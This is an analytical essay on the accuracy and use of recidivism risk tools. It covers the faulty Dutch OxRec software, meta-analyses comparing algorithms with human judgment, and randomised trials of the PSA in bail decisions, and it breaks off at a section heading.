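The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted it to data on 37,100 people who were in prison in Sweden at some point between 2001 and 2009. They then tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands and lowered its estimates, which had been too high for the Dutch. The three Dutch probation services adopted it in 2018. Officers entered facts such as age, income and drug misuse, and the software returned percentages and a category of low, medium or high. In 2023 and 2024, the services used it more than 43,500 times a year for reports that advise prosecutors and courts.

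On 12 February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its investigation, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). It had found three faults in the probation services' software, all present since 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This raised the estimates for people outside prison and lowered them for prisoners.
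- It treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, these people got the correct formula by accident.
- In the formula for general reoffending, drug misuse had a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users' estimates were too low.

The services introduced further errors when they adapted OxRec. To avoid discrimination, they left out migration background and gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. They also had no data on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the software treated everyone as free of it. The Inspectorate argues that properly removing a factor requires refitting all the weights, since each depends on the others. Eleven of the thirteen remaining factors also had different definitions from the original. For example, caring for one's children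 counted as work in the Netherlands but not in the Swedish data.

The Inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the faulty version and a correct one. For general reoffending, the faulty version put about 21% of combinations in the wrong category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category. None of the risk percentages it calculated was exactly right, though many were close.

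The simulation counted each combination of answers equally, including combinations that officers may rarely or never see, so it does not show what share of real people were put in the wrong category. That share could be higher or lower than 21%. News reports and officials have still sometimes described the results as a share of real cases. The Inspectorate's own press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), for example, puts the error at about a quarter of recommendations. The Inspectorate also did not examine how the faulty scores affected officers' advice.

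Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes how much the faults mattered. In an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he said the errors arose in the local software, without the original developers' involvement. He rejected the criticism that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the developers had revised it for the Dutch population. His team simulated 100,000 people and found that predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. He added that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness.

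Fazel is right that the swapped formulas don't count against the published model. But his average is less reassuring, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while still affecting individual prisoners. In the Inspectorate's simulation of general reoffending, 75% of estimates were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. The net error is only about 2 points, but estimates were off by about 5 on average, and some by more than 15. If Fazel's figure is also a net average, the two simulations may roughly agree.

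As with the Static Risk Assessment, comparing officers' scores would not have revealed the problem. But the developers had published the formula, so somebody with a list of correct answers could have found the swap in an afternoon. The services had too few software tests to catch it and never revalidated the tool after adopting it.

The officers were supposed to be a safeguard, since they could depart from the score if they gave reasons. But the software did not show them how much each factor counted, and they heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. In 2023 and 2024, their final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Many of those matches may reflect independent agreement, but more than seven years of daily use by professionals did not reveal the fault.

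The effect on people's sentences is unknown. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation service, could not rule out that some prisoners had left jail too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of the algorithms, and the State Secretary answered no. That answer offers little reassurance, since nobody had traced how the scores affected individual decisions.

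The Inspectorate told the services' directors about its first findings in July 2025, and they paused OxRec on the day the report came out. Between those dates, officers would have used it about 25,000 more times at the usual rate, although the services had begun correcting the software. A justice ministry memo, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), attributes the delay to the preparation needed for a careful pause. During the pause, officers were to rely on structured judgment, with checks such as review by a colleague. The memo cites efficiency and consistent advice as the reasons the services plan to bring OxRec back once they have fixed it.

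Those reasons still hold, since officers working without a formula would also make mistakes. But their mistakes would partly differ, so a second officer might catch the first one's. With OxRec, a second officer who entered the same facts would only have reproduced the error. An agency that replaces many assessors with one formula therefore needs to test the formula much more thoroughly than it would test any single assessor.

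### What would settle the question

There is little doubt that a formula fed from a database will give the same result each time it is run on the same data. An agency still needs to check that its software calculates the intended formula. It can do this by working through a set of cases by hand, comparing the results with the software's, and rerunning the cases after every change to the program. Testing two cases, one of a prisoner and one of a person on probation, would probably have revealed the swapped formulas in 2018.

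The comparison between LLMs and clinicians needs a larger experiment. A probation service could take several hundred closed files, including their irrelevant detail, and have three officers rate each one independently using a structured guide. Some officers would rate the same files again months later, when they had forgotten their first answers. A current LLM would use the same guide to rate every file ten times, then again with the request reworded, and again after the next update. For each method, the researchers would count how often repeated ratings put the same person in different risk categories, because officers and courts act on the category.

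The LLM could be called more consistent than officers if rerunning it, rewording the request and updating the model together moved fewer people between categories than a change of officer does. If rewording alone moved as many people as a change of officer, a prisoner's category would still depend on chance, through the wording of the request instead of the choice of officer.

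## Whether algorithms predict reoffending better than people

A consistent method can still be wrong, as the Dutch software was. The best direct evidence on accuracy is *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 31 studies comparing tools directly with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the unstructured judgments did.

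The result held across different populations, settings and measures of reoffending, and after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. They had registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a favourable result. The 31 studies gave 169 estimates of accuracy, an average of more than five each. Estimates from one study often describe the same people, so treating them as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this overlap.

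"Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, which could still be small. The finding concerns total scores, which on an SPJ guide leave out the assessor's final judgment. It therefore supports Meehl's recommendation to add up a fixed list of factors more directly than it supports a clinician's final rating.

### How large the advantage is

Older meta-analyses give an idea of the size. The same research group had collected them in an umbrella review, a review of reviews, called *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021). Four of the meta-analyses, by Mossman (1994), Bonta and colleagues (1998), Guy (2008), and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009), have results that convert to AUCs:

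| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Unstructured judgment | SPJ guide | Actuarial tool or statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossman | Violence | 0.67 | – | 0.71 |
| Bonta and colleagues | Violence | 0.55 | – | 0.65 |
| Bonta and colleagues | Any offence | 0.56 | – | 0.71 |
| Guy | Any offence | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Sexual offence | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Violence | 0.56 | – | 0.71 |
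| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Any offence | 0.53 | – | 0.75 |

Unstructured judgment would rank a person who reoffended as riskier than one who did not in 53 of 100 such pairs, and an actuarial tool would do so in 75, according to Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's figures for any offence. On Mossman's figures for violence, a formula would rank the pair correctly in only four more cases per 100 than human judgment would.

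The evidence behind these numbers is poor. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 of the original studies and rated 89% of them at high risk of bias. Nearly two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 12 compared unstructured judgment with a risk assessment tool in the same sample, and only 15 asked the assessor for an explicit judgment of risk. In 19 others, researchers inferred the judgment from a legal decision, such as a recommendation to release someone. But a judge may release a man she considers dangerous because his crime was minor or the jail is full. If he reoffends, the researchers would count her decision as a wrong prediction. Even the large analysis by Grove and colleagues, which has been a major part of the case for formulas since 2000, included only ten studies of offending.

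Several of these flaws favoured the tools. In most of the studies, professionals made the unstructured judgments as part of their work, while researchers always made the structured ratings, and only for research. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient will become violent may change his medication or keep him on the ward. If the patient then stays calm, the psychiatrist's forecast counts as an error. Many of the statistical models had also never been tested on new data. In Mossman's averages, the AUC for models was 0.89 on the data used to build them and 0.71 on new data.

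The umbrella review concluded that the evidence for tools did not meet current medical standards, although the researchers expected tools to prove more accurate. Their 2025 meta-analysis fills the most serious gap by using only direct comparisons, which makes it much harder to doubt that tools outperform unstructured judgment.

### Actuarial scores and structured judgment

The difference between actuarial instruments and SPJ guides is smaller, and Guy's figures for the two are almost identical. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal* describes two later meta-analyses, from 2011 and 2012, that also found neither type clearly better. In the 2011 analysis, which covered 68 studies, a tool's fit to the population and the outcome mattered more than its type. According to the same account, SPJ did particularly well in Guy's data when researchers used the assessor's final rating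 instead of the summed items. This is some evidence that the judgment step does not make predictions worse.

Sexual offending is a partial exception. Actuarial tools predicted it with an AUC of 0.68. SPJ guides had an AUC of 0.63, hardly better than unstructured judgment, though only six studies contributed to that figure. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact Child Sexual Offending*, a recent review, cites Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's data to show that forecasts tended to get worse when clinicians used their judgment to adjust an actuarial score. This is a problem for Farber's two-stage proposal, in which a clinician adjusts a model's baseline in the same way.

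Both camps have an interest in the result. Studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did, according to a 2013 meta-analysis that Palo Alto University cites, and none of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest. Guy wrote her analysis as a doctoral dissertation at Simon Fraser University, which also published the HCR-20. Her figures may well be right, but bias of that size is common in the field and could overturn a near-tie.

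### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Most comparisons of courts with algorithms also have a gap in their data, known as the selective labels problem. Researchers can see what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released.

Suppose judges in one city deal with 1,000 defendants, release 700 and detain 300. A new tool, tested on the same cases, rates exactly 300 of them high risk, but it often disagrees with the judges about who they are:

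| Tool's rating | Released by judges | New arrests among them | Detained by judges | New arrests if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (700 people) | 550 | 55 | 150 | Unknown |
| High risk (300 people) | 150 | 60 | 150 | Unknown |

The judges' decisions led to 115 new arrests. If the court followed the tool, it would release everyone in the first row and detain everyone in the second. This would prevent the 60 arrests in the second row but not the 55 in the first. It would also add an unknown number of arrests among the 150 low-scoring defendants whom the judges had detained.

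The obvious way to fill the gap is to assume that those 150 people resemble the 550 low-scoring people whom the judges released. One in ten of the 550 had a new arrest, so the 150 would add 15 and bring the tool's total to 70. On that assumption, the tool does much better than the judges.

But the judges had some reason to detain those 150 people. They may have seen facts that the tool lacks, such as a threat to a witness in open court. If 60% of the 150 would have had a new arrest, they would add 90 arrests and bring the tool's total to 145. The break-even point is 40%, or 60 arrests. The table doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 40%. A larger sample would not help, because it would still lack outcomes for the people the judges detained.

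### New York bail and the differences between judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses part of the problem by comparing judges in New York City. Some judges released many more defendants than others, but courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

Two such judges might have 100 cases each. The lenient one releases 90 people, 18 of whom miss court, and the strict one releases 80, 15 of whom miss court. An algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, without data on whether they missed court. If six of those ten did, 12 absentees remain among the 80 still released. The algorithm has then detained as many people as the strict judge, with 12 missed appearances instead of 15. Researchers can make this comparison without guessing what detained people would have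 done, because all 90 people the algorithm chose from were actually released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm trained on New York data was better than the stricter judges at choosing whom to jail. Their best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked all the defendants from scratch. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, since New York law directed judges to consider only the risk of flight.

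The two-judge comparison is valid only if cases were assigned close to randomly and lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using facts missing from the record. If lenient judges were unusually good at spotting the worst risks, some of the algorithm's apparent advantage would come from their ten detentions. The method can only add detentions to a lenient judge's list, so it cannot test what would happen if a court released people whom every judge detains. The larger simulation does release such people, so it must estimate their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records, as in the calculation that gave the tool 70 arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues checked how far hidden facts could change the result and still found gains, but the percentages are less reliable than the comparison between judges.

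The simulation also assumes that the court does what the algorithm recommends. A judge who detains the "wrong" person may have had an aim other than preventing missed appearances, such as protecting a particular victim. In a later randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decisions were more accurate than decisions by the PSA alone would have been, which is a reason for caution about applying the simulation's result to other places and tools.

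### A checklist with two items

An algorithm may not need to be complicated to beat judges. Jung and colleagues tested a checklist with two items, the defendant's age and the number of past failures to appear. According to Brookings, their simulation suggested that judges who followed the checklist would have detained 30% fewer defendants with no matching rise in pretrial misconduct.

They built it with select-regress-and-round, a method that *Psychological AI* presents as a mix of machine learning and psychology. A program selects the few most useful factors, a regression estimates a weight for each, and the designer rounds the weights to small whole numbers, so a weight of 2.3 becomes 2. Rounding discards information but can improve forecasts, because some of the precision in a fitted weight reflects chance patterns in the sample.

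A judge could work out such a score in her head and announce it in open court. But Jung and colleagues' result also comes from a simulation, and it too lacks outcomes for detained defendants. The 30% figure shows how much could be gained if defendants with similar records behave alike, but it doesn't measure how often judges knew something that made a defendant an exception.

### When lay people matched COMPAS

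Experiments with written case descriptions can avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because researchers can choose cases whose outcomes are known. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published one that seemed to undermine the case for algorithms. They recruited 400 people online, most with no experience of criminal justice, and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and prior adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and COMPAS, the commercial tool, was right 65% of the time.

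Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had helped the human participants. The descriptions contained only a few, strongly predictive facts, participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and almost half the defendants had reoffended, so a guess of 50% was close to the actual rate. Judges have long case files and seldom learn whether defendants reoffended. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed these conditions one at a time.

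Under the original conditions, the result was nearly the same as before, with people right in 64% of cases and COMPAS in 65%. The gap was wider for violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS was right in 89% of cases, people who received feedback in 83%, and people who did not in only 60%, although they had been told repeatedly in the instructions how rare such arrests were.

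The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that no defendant would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time. The result is more informative about the people's errors. At 60% accuracy, they would misjudge 400 of 1,000 defendants. Only about 110 of those defendants would be arrested for violence, so at least 290 of the errors must be false positives. Feedback mostly led participants to predict arrest less often. Courts could give judges similar feedback by recording each judge's estimates and later reporting what happened, though Lin and colleagues expect it to help less with telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones than with correcting overprediction.

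Ranking is a better measure of how well people or formulas can tell who is more likely to reoffend. Lin and colleagues used records of people on probation in a south-western state, 9% of whom went back to prison. Besides a short description of each person, they gave participants ten further facts, about things such as work, friends and drug use. If the probation service could closely supervise only half of these people, a random half would include about 50% of those who later went back to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58%. The figure was 74% for a points table called the LSI-R and 80% for a simple regression fitted to the same facts. With only the short descriptions, people had ranked cases about as well as the formulas. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely changed how well people ranked cases.

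These experiments suggest that much of a tool's value comes from directing the assessor to a few facts. They do not test whether people can notice a relevant fact that the tool leaves out. Lin and colleagues turned the scores on the LSI-R's own factors into sentences, so the participants never saw such a fact. Judges and probation officers, who were not among the participants, might know better which facts matter, but they would also have to find them among the irrelevant details of a real file.

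Some writers still cite the 2018 result without the later work. *Psychological AI*, for example, states flatly that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers. That was true of one task, in which the workers were given five facts about each case and instant feedback.

### What the accuracy means for 100 people

An AUC of 0.70 is a poor guide to how often a tool wrongly labels someone dangerous. A 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues, which covered 73 samples and 24,827 people, provides more direct evidence. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that 41% of the people whom violence tools rated moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, so 59% did not. Among those rated moderate or high risk of sexual offending, 77% did not commit a sexual offence. For tools that predict any offence, 48% of the people with such a rating did not offend.

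Because the 41% combines the moderate and high categories, people in the high category alone may well have offended at a higher rate. Some later accounts, including Palo Alto University's, describe the combined group as "high risk".

The tools did better at identifying people who were safe to release. Of those they predicted would not be violent, 91% were not. That figure is high partly, again, because most people do not commit a violent offence.

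All of these percentages depend partly on how common violence is in the group being assessed. Suppose a tool flags 70% of future violent offenders and 30% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 where 250 will be violent, it flags 175 of them and 225 others, so 44% of the people it flags go on to be violent. In a group of 1,000 where only 100 will be violent, it flags 70 of them and 270 others, and the share falls to 21%. A prison that uses a predictive value from a high-security hospital could therefore badly misinform a parole board.

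The 59 false positives are troubling given the field's history. In 1981 the legal scholar John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most one time in three. Two years later, in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association argued before the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness. The Court refused to bar the testimony, and compared the request to asking it to "disinvent the wheel". *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* observes that a high rate of false positives discredited those clinical forecasts, and argues that it is too simple to say that modern instruments are better.

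Of every 100 people flagged as likely to be violent, about 67 were false positives under unstructured judgment, compared with 59 when tools were used. The comparison is rough, because the old studies followed different people for different periods, and where violence is rarer, a larger share of the people a tool flags will be false positives even if it works equally well. This comparison does not overturn the 2025 meta-analysis, which compared methods on the same people. But a tool can be clearly better than unstructured judgment and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If a statute allows detention only of someone who will probably be violent, a moderate or high rating does not on average meet that standard.

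### Machine learning and language models

Machine learning has so far added less than its reputation suggests. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review with searches up to September 2025, found 38 studies of 40 models, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98. Only three of the studies tested a model on data from outside the original setting, and about a fifth reported calibration. The reviewers rated 82% at high risk of bias, partly because flexible models can fit chance patterns in small samples. Given how far Mossman's averages fell on new data, an AUC of 0.98 deserves very little trust if the model hasn't been tested on such data.

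In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a plain regression predicted correctly for 68% of the Broward County defendants, and COMPAS for 65%. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, according to *Psychological AI*. The regression used only the few facts in the short descriptions, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other defendants from the same county. An agency may therefore gain more from refitting a simple tool to its own records than from buying a complicated one.

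In *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage for health and crime outcomes*, Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) concluded that the evidence does not support routine police use of most existing tools. They also concluded that some newer tools, built from large datasets, perform better and have more openly reported results. Large samples and honest testing probably explain much of the better performance, whatever the type of model.

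There is hardly any evidence on how accurately LLMs predict reoffending. Farber's pilot had no outcomes to check, and many of the LLMs' answers in *AgenticSimLaw* were unusable. No published study appears to have compared a 2026 model with a points table and experienced assessors on the same real files. Such a test would also need cases that were not in the model's training data. The Broward County data have been public for years, so a model's training text may include the defendants' outcomes, and a good score on them could partly reflect memorization.

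An LLM could still be more accurate than a points table, because it can use facts that appear only in a file's narrative. Lin and colleagues' regression did predict better with ten extra facts, but somebody had already chosen those facts because they predict reoffending and converted them into scores. That result doesn't show whether an LLM can find the few useful facts in 300 pages, and neither does general progress in LLMs.

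### What would settle the question

Viljoen and colleagues describe how to compare structured and unstructured assessments fairly. Assessors should state their own estimate on a scale, so that nobody has to infer it from a release decision. The same kind of person should make both types of assessment, for the same purpose. Viljoen and colleagues recommend both controlled experiments, which are more rigorous, and studies in real services, which are closer to practice.

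Prisons offer a way to obtain the missing outcomes, because most prisoners who reach the end of a fixed sentence leave whatever anyone thinks of their risk. A prison service could collect forecasts in the month before such releases and then follow everyone for two years. One group of officers would give an unstructured estimate from the file and an interview, and another would use an SPJ guide. A points table, a model fitted to local records and a current LLM would each rate the same people. No assessor would see another's forecast. Officers would write down any decisive fact they thought the formulas lacked, which would also provide the test of broken legs that Grove and Meehl could not find.

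The researchers would compare ranking, calibration and the number of false positives at the cutoff the service uses. They would need interviews about undetected offences as well as arrest records, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If officers who interviewed people ranked them better than the best formula did, and the result held in a second prison system, the general claim that formulas predict better would be wrong for this kind of forecast. If the LLM predicted better than the points table for people released after its training ended, that would be a reason to accept its less repeatable scores. Bail would still need its own study, because defendants awaiting trial differ from people who have just served a sentence. Comparing lenient and strict judges remains the best method for studying bail.

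## What people do with a score in front of them

In most courts, a judge reads the algorithm's recommendation and then decides. Comparisons between judges and algorithms usually leave out this step and assume that the court would do whatever the algorithm recommends. How much good or harm a tool does therefore depends on whether judges follow it, as well as on how accurate it is.

### The Dane County trial

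The best evidence on how a score affects decisions comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or sets cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. A computer produced a PSA recommendation for each case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen half.

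Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The counts come from their 2024 preprint:

| | Judge and PSA both for release | Judge releases, PSA recommends bail | Judge sets bail, PSA recommends release | Judge and PSA both for bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA (943 people) | 510 | 195 | 89 | 149 |
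| Judge saw the PSA (948 people) | 543 | 162 | 70 | 173 |

The judge's decisions differed from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it. Seeing the recommendation reduced this to 24.5%. In most of the disagreements, the PSA recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision.

More agreement with the score is an improvement only if the judge's decisions also become more accurate. In bail decisions, a false negative is a person released on a signature bond who is arrested again, and a false positive is a person given cash bail who would not have been arrested again if released without it. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because they can't observe what people given cash bail would have done without it. This is known as the selective labels problem.

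Random assignment avoids this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, unnecessary bail must fall by the same amount in that group. Imai (2025), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, gives the numbers needed for a rough check. The judge released 705 people in each group. Without the PSA, 211 of them had a new arrest and 494 did not, compared with 202 and 503 with the PSA. False negatives therefore fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of the whole group, and false positives fell by about 0.7 points.

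On these raw counts, the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases when the PSA was available. The margin of error is about 7 per 100 either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the defendants and also found no significant improvement. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### How the trial can judge an algorithm that never decided a case

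The PSA never set bail alone in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same errors, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge released 195 people against its recommendation, and their later arrests are known. Suppose 60 of them were arrested again. Following the PSA would have avoided those 60 false negatives but imposed unnecessary bail on the other 135.

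The judge also set bail for 89 people whom the PSA recommended releasing, and nobody knows how many of them would have had a new arrest if released. If none would have, following the PSA would have spared all 89 unnecessary bail but still produced 46 more false positives than the judge did (135 minus 89). If all 89 would have had a new arrest, it would have produced 135 more. The PSA therefore makes more false positives whatever those 89 people would have done, but it could make anywhere from 60 fewer false negatives than the judge to 29 more.

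The real results followed the same pattern. The PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, generally with no significant difference in false negatives. The increase in unnecessary bail was clear for non-white and for male arrestees.

Whether the judge or the PSA is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the best case for the PSA is 60 fewer false negatives (new arrests) and 46 more false positives (unnecessary bail orders). Even then, the judge is better if one unnecessary bail order is more than about 1.3 times as bad as one new arrest (60 ÷ 46). In the worst case, the PSA makes more errors of both kinds, so we can't conclude from the data that it is better, however the two errors are weighted.

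In the trial, after allowing for chance, the ratio for new arrests was 1.78. A longer version of the analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), gives 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for violent crime. The last figure means the judge was preferable even if one unnecessary bail order was only about a third as bad as one new violent arrest. Violent arrests were rare, so nearly all the extra bail would have been unnecessary to prevent them. The PSA alone was never clearly preferable.

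Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it each person's PSA factors, and asked it to choose bail or release and explain why. It too would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. The model was at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the police account of the arrest, the lawyers' arguments, or information about how often released people were arrested again. A newer model with the full file might do better.

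The researchers also looked for cases in which a score helps. The best rule they found was to show the judge the PSA only when the person had fairly high scores for missed court dates and new arrests and also had the violence flag. That rule would have reduced the judge's errors by only about one case in 100. A rule for when the judge should follow the PSA also applied only to these extreme cases, and its guaranteed gain was smaller, at 0.4 cases per 100.

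### The final results

The 2025 paper used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues, had already reported the final results in January 2024. Those results confirm that the score changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

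These changes had no detectable effect on any outcome the county hoped to improve. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The summary of the final results does not report whether that pattern lasted.

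Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from low to high scores. The other is that cash bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after release on a signature bond but not after, say, low cash bail.

If the second explanation is right, even an excellent score could not have reduced crime much. Suppose seeing the score changes the bail decision for one defendant in ten, and the bail decision affects whether 5% of those defendants are arrested again. The share of all defendants arrested again could then change by at most half a percentage point. A trial would need more than 120,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. The lack of an effect on crime is therefore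 weak evidence about the score's quality and stronger evidence that bail was a poor way to prevent crime.

### Utah, where the judges were harsher than the score

In a sister trial in Utah, judges disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction, usually setting cash bail even when it recommended release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. On the published figures, judges who had not seen the PSA released about 20% of the people it recommended for release, compared with 28% for judges who had seen it. Overall agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points, close to the increase in Dane County.

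Whether this was an improvement again depends on how one weighs the possible harms. Seeing the PSA made the Utah judges more lenient, so it looks better the more harmful one considers cash bail. The researchers could say more about individual cases than in Dane County because they had everything the judges saw, including the officer's written account of the arrest, and could compare people whose files were alike. They still had to assume that nothing outside the file influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour.

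Imai and colleagues also argue that a judge needs to know what difference bail would make, whereas a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene. Some people will stay out of trouble with or without bail, and others will be arrested again either way. Bail prevents an arrest only for a third group, and for a fourth it makes an arrest more likely, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A man in the second group can therefore have the highest score even though bail would not prevent his arrest.

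### Most judges' overrides

Several other studies have examined whether judges are right to override a tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The more successful judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events.

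The studies differ in ways that can reconcile this result with the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA would have done alone.

The first difference is that the Dane County analysis made its comparison with the decisions of a single judge, according to Harvard Gazette (2024), and that judge could have belonged to the better 10%. The PSA may also have been a weaker tool in Dane County than the algorithm was in the other city.

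The cutoff for recommending bail also matters. In the Dane County group where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended bail for 344 people, while the judge set bail for 238. Setting bail for 106 more people will usually lead to more unnecessary bail, even if the PSA ranks defendants better than the judge does. Much of the PSA's poor showing may therefore come from the local policy that converts scores into recommendations. Utah's policy made the PSA more lenient than the judges. Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among the people released, which is a different test from counting unnecessary bail.

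The two studies' findings on overrides are more similar than they first appear. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the PSA helped the judge override it correctly. A judge who is good at setting bail may still not be good at telling when a particular recommendation is wrong.

Pressure on judges also affects whether they follow a tool. A later paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), finds that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges were more likely avoiding blame for releasing someone the algorithm had marked as dangerous than learning to trust a good forecast.

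### Kentucky and the unequal use of leniency

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes soon wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

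A recommendation can affect judges even when it tells them nothing new about risk. Albright compared Kentucky judges' bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can cite the official advice to release if the defendant commits a crime.

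This protection did not benefit all defendants equally. In a 2023 version of the study, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

A racial gap in bail decisions can appear even if no judge treats defendants differently because of race. Suppose two judges each give lenient bail to 40% of defendants. One has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the other has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. The first judge starts following the recommendations and raises the rate to 60%, while the second ignores them. White defendants now get lenient bail 56% of the time and Black defendants 44%, up from 40% for both. A court that looked only at the formula, or only at each judge separately, would not find the gap. Individual judges may also treat Black and white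 defendants differently, which would add to it.

People sometimes credit a risk score with changes it did not cause. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2014 along with other policy changes. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, most of the changes in release conditions came at a stage before staff had completed the PSA report, so judges could not have been reacting to it.

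### Sparing the young

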